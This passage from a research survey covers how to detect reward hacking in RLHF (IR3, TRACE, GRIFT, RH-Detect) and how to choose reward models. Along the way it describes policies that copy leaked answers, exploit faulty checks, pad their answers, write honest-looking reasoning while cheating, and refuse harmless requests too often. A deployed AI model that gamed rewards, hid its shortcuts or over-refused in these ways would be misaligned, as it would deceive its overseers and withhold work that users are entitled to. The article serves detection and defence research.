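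They added R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They also tested a simpler version that retrains only the scoring layer, without using the policy's hidden states. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Policy and test | RLOO | With scoring-layer updates only | With R2M |
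| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% in the Qwen run and to 78.6% in the Llama run. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the Llama win rate fell to 25.4%, lower than with RLOO alone.

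These gains are surprising because the new training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If it overrates padded answers, the pairs will teach it to prefer padding more strongly. That may be why the simpler version did so badly on summaries. R2M's improved accuracy suggests that the hidden states partly counteract this, but the accuracy test used UltraFeedback answers, which came from other models, so it doesn't show how well the reward model judges the answers of a policy that has been optimising against it.

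The training curves show that reward hacking is hard to recognise from reward and distance alone. With R2M, the policy earned higher rewards than with plain RLOO and moved further from its reference model, which often happens during reward hacking. Yet its win rate was also higher, and the Llama policy's answers were about 8% shorter. The researchers suspect that the term that spreads out rewards also raises the scores of good answers, so some of the increase in reward may have come from the reward model itself.

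A developer who uses R2M needs a frozen copy of the original reward model as well as the base policy, because rewards from different training steps aren't on the same scale. Agreement between the policy and an R2M reward model is also weaker evidence than usual, because the reward model gets part of its input from the policy.

### Recovering the reward from the trained policy (IR3)

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers the reward that would explain the trained policy's behaviour. It needs only samples from the trained and base policies, not the original reward model or any token probabilities.

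For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and four from the base policy, and train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer. If the trained policy follows the closed form for the KL-penalised optimum, the probability that answer i is the one from the trained policy is

$$\frac{\exp(R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j)}$$

where R is the reward divided by β. The base policy's probabilities and Z(x) cancel. The network therefore learns the implicit reward (divided by β) from examples, up to a constant for each prompt.

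In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the network should learn that B leads A by 4, which is the reward model's two-point lead divided by β. It should learn this whether or not B is the better answer. An accurate reconstruction of a flawed reward includes its flaws, so the rest of the method has to separate them from legitimate preferences.

The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each active feature raises or lowers the reconstructed reward by a known amount. Using roughly 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacked, the researchers look for features that raise the reward of these answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual. The hacking score of a new answer is the total contribution of those features.

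For padded answers, the method found 22 such features, including ones for verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For a policy that refused too many harmless requests, the method found 19 features, including ones for stock refusals and hedging.

Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on policies based on Llama 2 7B, each trained on one of five known reward models. The Spearman correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but the detailed results show it as the maximum.) They then measured how well the hacking score separates hacked answers from others. The table compares its AUROC with those of the training reward alone and a simple rule for each type of hacking.

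| Type of hacking | Training reward | Simple rule | IR3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High proxy reward, low gold reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The IR3 experiments by Beigi and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence for RLHF because they use learned reward models and familiar faults. Penalising the suspicious features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

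IR3's main weakness is that it needs labelled examples of the type of hacking in question, such as a few hundred padded answers, so it may miss a fault that nobody has noticed yet. It also runs after training. A developer could apply it to a checkpoint partway through, but each reconstruction uses about 50,000 contrast examples. With 5,000, the correlation in one test dropped from 0.89 to 0.79.

### Leaked answers and faulty checks

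Many reasoning models train on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model hacks this reward when it passes without solving the problem, for example by copying a leaked answer or exploiting a faulty test. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their scores in this setting, and there are good reasons to expect both scores to do badly.

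If SEAM's reference answer passes, its reward is 1, and no wrong answer can score higher. Every error is therefore zero, even if the program accepts all thirty wrong answers.

PACS is undefined whenever all the sampled answers pass or all fail, because the rewards don't vary. It could also miss hacks that change very little text. Suppose a faulty check accepts any negative number, and the policy learns to put a minus sign before its final answer. Even if the base policy gave that minus sign a probability of 1 in 10,000, the sign would lower the average log-probability of a 300-token answer by only about 0.03 per token.

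In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built this loophole into a set of maths problems. They call it a "reward model" loophole, but the reward came from a rule-based check, not a model trained on human preferences. In a similar coding task, the check accepted any program containing the word "else". They also leaked correct answers in the prompt, in one case disguised as the problem's ID number. Policies learned to exploit these loopholes while writing chains of thought (the reasoning before the final answer) that looked like honest attempts.

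The TRACE detector is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. It cuts off the policy's chain of thought at several points, makes the policy answer immediately, and records the average reward of these early answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. A policy that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost at once, so it scores higher than one that needs most of its reasoning to solve the problem.

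Wang and colleagues count a TRACE score as high if it exceeds the policy's average score before reinforcement learning. This applies the frozen-reference rule to a different signal and is the closest thing to a test of that rule. As one policy learned to use leaked answers, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a policy trained without leaks stayed low. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting policy rose similarly in both runs, so neither distinguished the hacking run from the honest one.

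The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the chain of thought and looked for signs of cheating. They measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacked with the share of hacked answers that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For a Qwen 2.5 3B policy trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored almost 1.0 on maths, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

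TRACE depends on a starting policy that doesn't already take shortcuts. If the policy already copies leaked answers, the threshold will be too high. The method also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess without reasoning. Using the score as a training penalty would be risky because the policy might learn to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning, though the researchers haven't tested this.

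Another detector, GRIFT, handles multiple-choice questions better. It was introduced in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the TRACE paper. GRIFT describes each response by the gradient of its log-likelihood, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the response more likely. PACS instead uses the size of the log-likelihood.

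Full gradients are too large to store for every response, so the method uses only the gradients of small modules added in five layers and compresses them into a short vector, the fingerprint. The standard k-means algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A person or a strong language model then inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacking. The experiments used a language model.

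On multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a language model reading the reasoning. On code with leaked solutions, their F1 scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. GPT-5 labeled which responses to the logic questions were hacked, so those results depend partly on how accurate its labels are.

On maths problems with leaked answers, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, where TRACE scored at most 0.53. TRACE's near-perfect maths result is consistent with this, because its developers measured it only after the hacking policy was earning more reward than an honest one. TRACE seems to detect this hack reliably once the hack is well established, while GRIFT detects it earlier.

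GRIFT detects hacking less well late in training, because once more than 90% of the responses are hacked, k-means tends to split that large group in two. The algorithm also produces two clusters when there is no hacking, so the person who inspects them has to be willing to conclude that neither is suspicious.

Detecting reward hacking early is useful because the policy still behaves honestly some of the time, and it can be trained on that behaviour. The researchers stopped training before hacking became dominant and sampled responses that passed the check. For each detector, they removed the responses it flagged and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table shows ordinary test accuracy for the logic questions, and accuracy without help from leaked answers for maths and code.

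| | Maths | Code | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy when training stopped | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

The policy that continued training on maths solved 67.9% of problems when the prompt leaked the answer and only 5.7% otherwise. Filtering with GRIFT prevented that collapse, but accuracy was still well below the 48.4% that the same model reached when it trained on prompts without leaks. Fixing the prompts is therefore better than filtering when the developer knows what is wrong with them.

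The next table compares the three detectors. Their AUROC and F1 figures aren't comparable with each other.

| Detector | Reward used in the tests | What it needs | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IR3 | Learned reward models | Answers from the trained and base policies, plus 100 to 500 hacked examples | AUROC 0.86 to 0.91 | May miss unfamiliar types of hacking |
| TRACE | Pass/fail checks with leaked answers or faulty rules | A chain of thought, early answers from the policy, the reward function and an honest starting policy | F1 of about 0.6 on code and almost 1.0 on maths, both with leaked answers | Tasks that need little reasoning |
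| GRIFT | Pass/fail checks with leaked answers or multiple-choice questions | The model's weights and an inspection of 32 responses | F1 of about 0.8 on code and logic | Runs where nearly every response is hacked |

Of the three methods, only IR3 has direct evidence from ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model. TRACE could in principle use a learned reward, but many chat answers need little reasoning, and flattery doesn't obviously take less effort than an honest reply. Gradient fingerprints don't depend on the type of reward, so they seem easier to adapt than TRACE.

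### Do detectors work on unfamiliar data?

All these results come from data similar to what the researchers designed the detector for. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) shows how much performance can vary between datasets. It combines parts of eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tests six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Each model read a task and a response and estimated the probability of hacking. The paper does not test IR3, GRIFT or the TRACE method, although one of its datasets, from the company Patronus, is also called TRACE.

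The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an overall AUROC of 0.962, and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had 0.817. Two of the datasets contain long records of models using tools over many steps. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 points less accurate on these than on the rest. Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%. The datasets also differ in other ways, including length, type of hacking and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

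In Quan and colleagues' work, the category closest to reward hacking in RLHF is output style gaming, where a response earns a high score through features such as length or flattering words. The same four models classified 91 to 95% of these responses correctly. However, many of the examples come from tasks that state the flawed scoring rule in the prompt. When a reward model has a hidden preference for padding, the prompt doesn't reveal it.

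Training a detector on more data didn't reliably solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A model fine-tuned on free-form responses reached 0.997 on new free-form responses but 0.445, slightly below chance, on multiple-choice questions. A developer who validates a PACS threshold or an IR3 feature set on one kind of prompt should expect similar drops in performance on another.

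Even a detector that transfers well will raise many false alarms if hacking is rare. Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 3.5% of the clean transcripts. If about half of the test transcripts were hacked, its 93% accuracy implies that it caught about 90% of them. At the same error rates, in a training run where 1% of responses are hacked, only about one in five flagged responses would be a real case.

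## Using the score to choose between reward models

A developer can avoid some reward hacking by starting with a better reward model. The usual test is accuracy on labelled preference pairs, meaning the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. This test takes little compute and involves no reinforcement learning, but it doesn't directly measure how good the policy will be after training, which is what the developer wants to know.

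### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the connection in a synthetic experiment. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then trained one policy on each reward model. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as candidates. For a policy π trained on a candidate, they computed

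$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{J(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}$$

where J is a policy's average gold reward and π_gold is the policy trained directly on the gold reward model. A value of 1 means that using the candidate cost nothing, and 0 means that training achieved nothing.

The Spearman correlation between a candidate's accuracy and this ratio was 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They also ranked the nine policies and took the reciprocal of the most accurate candidate's rank. With PPO, this reciprocal averaged 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one.

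Choosing between real reward models is probably harder than choosing between ones trained on randomly flipped labels. Those differ mainly in how noisy they are, while the best public reward models have different systematic faults. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the benchmark RewardBench correlate negatively with results after RLHF.

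Suppose a reward model's errors are all noise, so that its reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If its accuracy is a, each extra point of reward brings cos²(πa) points of true quality on average (here π is the number). That is 0.35 points at 70% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%. Wen and colleagues solved an equivalent equation numerically and found that some reward models didn't fit it. Reward models with similar accuracy could behave very differently under heavy optimisation, with gold reward levelling off for some and falling for others.

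The choice of test answers also matters. A reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results best when it was measured on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to rank good answers correctly. This is another reason to distrust easy pairs such as SEAM's.

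Taking the test answers from the policy's starting model helped slightly, and only under PPO. There it gave a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original RewardBench answers and 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models. Under best-of-n, it gave the lowest correlation.

### The same reward model with a different policy

A reward model that overrates insults is harmless to a policy that is never rude, because reinforcement learning rewards only what the policy writes. The best reward model can therefore differ between policies.

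Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a large effect of this kind. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so chance is 25%. They scored 113 reward models and used each to choose the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of its chosen answers on ordinary tasks was 0.87.

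They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine built from Tulu 3, with preference data that included the PPO prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu 3, with preference data from another source | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
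| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built from Tulu 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made almost no difference, much like the saturation Lu and colleagues saw. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage and developers should copy a top model's training recipe rather than download the model.

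The evidence for that advice is thin. It comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, and Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The PPO experiments used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, so they didn't include a Qwen or Gemma reward model.

Other results don't show a clear benefit from shared lineage. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy with several reward models. With Skywork's 8B reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1, the policy scored 50.0 on AlpacaEval and 39.8 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat answers. With one InternLM reward model, it scored 48.6 on AlpacaEval and 45.3 on Arena-Hard, and with another it scored 51.7 and 37.3. These reward models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect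 of lineage, but an effect as large as the one in the PPO table should have been visible.

A reward model's preference data may matter more than its base model. *PoEM* (2026) compares a large Skywork reward model, built on Llama, with five smaller ones trained on the same preferences but built on a mix of Qwen and Llama models. A weighted sum of the smaller models' rewards explained 87% of the variation in the large model's rewards across answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%.

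Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers slightly higher when they come from the language model the reward model is built on, or from its relatives. Their study compared rankings of eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. This bias could lower a reward model's disagreement with a related policy without improving the reward model's judgments, as could the word preferences that Christian and colleagues traced to base models.

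### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors actually hurt training. Their theory covers a single prompt and a simplified policy, which gives each answer a score (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities. If the answers have nothing in common, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

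$$\pi(y)\,[r(y)-V]$$

where V is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains from its own update only if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. The effect of an error therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward.

| Error | Condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong reward that is below the policy's starting average | The answer isn't the best one | Usually harmless |
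| A wrong reward for answers the policy rarely writes | Training is short enough | Harmless |
| Too low a reward for a mediocre answer | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can be helpful |
| A middling reward for a bad answer | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can slow training |
| A higher reward for a bad answer than for the best one | None | Can cause reward hacking |

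The most surprising reward model errors are those that help the policy learn. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many bad answers. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. Each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer therefore becomes more common and the best one rarer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer has an above-average reward, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough.

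Qwen3 1.7B, a real language model, showed a similar effect when trained on prompts with two checkable constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the policy, giving half the reward for meeting one constraint could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. There were exceptions, and both schemes usually worked when the constraints were about equally hard.

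The result about rare answers also has a limit. If the reward model is wrong only about a certain set of answers, the trained policy stays close to the one that correct rewards would have produced, provided the set's starting probability is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

ε is the permitted difference between the two policies (as total variation distance), Δ is the largest reward error, B is the largest size of an answer's feature vector, and T is the length of training. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, the set's probability must be below about 1 in 7,400 for T = 0.5, and below 1 in 24 billion for T = 2. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a higher probability may be acceptable in real training. But it fits the earlier finding that a rare, overrated answer can receive most of the policy's probability at the KL-penalised optimum, which is where training would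 end if it ran long enough.

### Does likelihood weighting help?

In principle, this favors SEAM's original definition over the log version because the original gives likely answers more weight. But the guarantee concerns the combined probability of all misjudged answers, so weighting each answer by the probability of its exact string can make a common fault such as padding look negligible.

Shang and colleagues tested weighting directly. They trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. For each policy, they correlated several versions of accuracy with the gain in gold reward. One version, harm-aware accuracy, doesn't count a wrongly ranked pair if the worse answer's reward is below the average reward of the policy's own answers. Another multiplies each example's weight by its answers'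 length-normalised probabilities.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. Likelihood weighting didn't help consistently. The best correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the ordering of the measures is tentative. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

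Length normalisation flattens the weights here, as it does in SEAM, so this wasn't a strong test of weighting. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error when the reward model scores both an excellent answer and a poor one below average but ranks the poor one higher. Training would still push the policy away from the excellent answer.

### When lower disagreement is the worse choice

Suppose a policy writes one of four equally long answers, and two reward models score them.

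| Answer | True quality | Log-probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −30 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −31 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −32 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −33 | 0 | 2 |

Reward model 1 ranks the answers in the same order as the policy. The next table compares the two, with the final row calculated at the KL-penalised optimum for β = 0.5. If we count only these four answers, the policy's average quality before training is 1.53.

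| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean PACS | 0 | 1.34 |
| Accuracy over the six pairs | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy with pairs weighted by likelihood | 20% | 91% |
| Average quality after training | 1.10 | 2.93 |

If a developer chose the reward model with the lower PACS, reward model 1, training would make the policy worse by strengthening its mistaken preference for A. Reward model 2 would correct that preference. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish the two reward models, but weighting each pair by the product of its answers' probabilities does, because reward model 2's mistakes all involve D, which the policy rarely produces.

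Choosing the reward model with the higher PACS would be no safer. A third reward model that exactly reversed the policy's ordering would have a mean PACS of 1.79 and reduce average quality to 0.77.

The first case is a realistic risk when the reward comes from a model closely related to the policy. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), which uses a second language model to supply the reward, argues that a second model from the policy's own family can only re-weight outputs that are already likely under the policy. A reward model trained on human preferences has another source of information, so the problem should be milder, but it doesn't disappear.

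### Ranking whole policies (PPAC)

The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) tests a reward model on a series of policies whose order of quality is already known. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, designed it for tasks with many steps, such as robot control. It needs labelled pairs of trajectories (records of states and actions) that start from the same state, so it isn't label-free. It works as follows:

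1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward an expert would collect after taking action a in state s.
2. Train a first policy, π₁, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve the policy repeatedly with the update

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp(\hat A_k(s,a)/\alpha)$$

where Â_k is Q(s, a) minus its average under π_k, and α limits the size of each change. Keep several policies from the series, roughly evenly spaced in estimated value.

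4. Run each of these policies from the starting state of each labelled pair, and add up the rewards that the candidate reward model gives, with later rewards discounted.
5. Rank the policies by their average totals, and compute the Spearman correlation with the order in which step 3 produced them. PPAC is the average over all starting states.

The update has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with Â_k in place of the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that every update improves the policy if Q is right and the updates are exact. They also assume that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy.

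The PPAC experiments used DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared PPAC with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). TAC is Kendall's rank correlation between people's ordering of behaviour and the reward function's.

| Candidate reward | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC | TAC on both |
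| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward, reshaped without changing the best policy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward plus a small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| True reward plus a large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

PPAC separates the flawed rewards from the true one, but TAC doesn't. TAC also seems to need a fair amount of data. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), it needed about 100 comparisons before it predicted later preferences clearly better than chance.

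However, Wang and colleagues ranked the five rewards by how they were designed and didn't check PPAC against policies trained on them. The bottom row is also odd, since an uninformative reward should score around 0. In DoorKey, a positive constant reward may favour slow agents because they take more steps, but that wouldn't explain the HalfCheetah result.

The experiments include no language models. Applying the method to them would be difficult because preference datasets usually mix answers from many models, which violates the single-expert assumption. A simpler version would take several language models that human raters have ranked by quality and check whether each candidate reward model gives higher average rewards to the better ones.

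Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two reward functions without using a series of policies. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, then measures the correlation ρ between their rewards over a fixed collection of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). When each prompt gets a single answer, the first step amounts to subtracting each prompt's mean reward. PACS makes a similar comparison within a prompt, using the policy's log-probability in place of the second reward function.

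A developer would need the true reward to judge a reward model's quality with EPIC, but it isn't available in RLHF. EPIC can compare two candidates without the true reward, but this only measures how similar they are. PPAC uses labelled trajectories instead of the true reward, but it requires estimating Q and running the policies.

### What to add to labelled accuracy

Disagreement between two candidate reward models is more useful here than either one's disagreement with the policy, because it shows which answers people should label. If both candidates prefer the same answer, a label can't change the difference in their accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes searching a large unlabelled pool for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. A strong language model then judges those pairs, but people could judge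 them instead.

Labelling only the pairs on which two reward models disagree can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to tell which model is better. Suppose the models are right on 70% and 75% of pairs and disagree on 20%. The better one is then right in 62.5% of the disagreements. About 125 labelled disagreements give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, whereas pairs chosen at random would require about 620 labels. The labelled pairs should be a random sample of the disagreements on the current policy's answers, since the most extreme disagreements may not be typical.

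A developer can also learn from the rewards given to the policy's own answers, without any labels. If these rewards hardly vary, training may be slow, as Shang and colleagues note from earlier work. If they rise steeply with length, the policy will probably learn to pad its answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy tended to earn more reward by writing longer answers, while with the largest, answer length was much more stable. The paper found that such weaknesses affected the outcome of RLHF more than other differences between the reward models did.

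These checks can reduce a long list of candidates to two or three. The developer can then compare those in short training runs and have people judge the resulting policies. *PoEM* might replace some of those runs, because it predicts the trained policy by combining policies already trained on other reward models. On 325 of 347 prompts, its prediction for the large Skywork reward model, made from the five smaller Skywork models, was closer to the real trained policy than a second training run was. However, the developer needs suitable policies to combine and still has to find out whether people like the predicted policy's answers.
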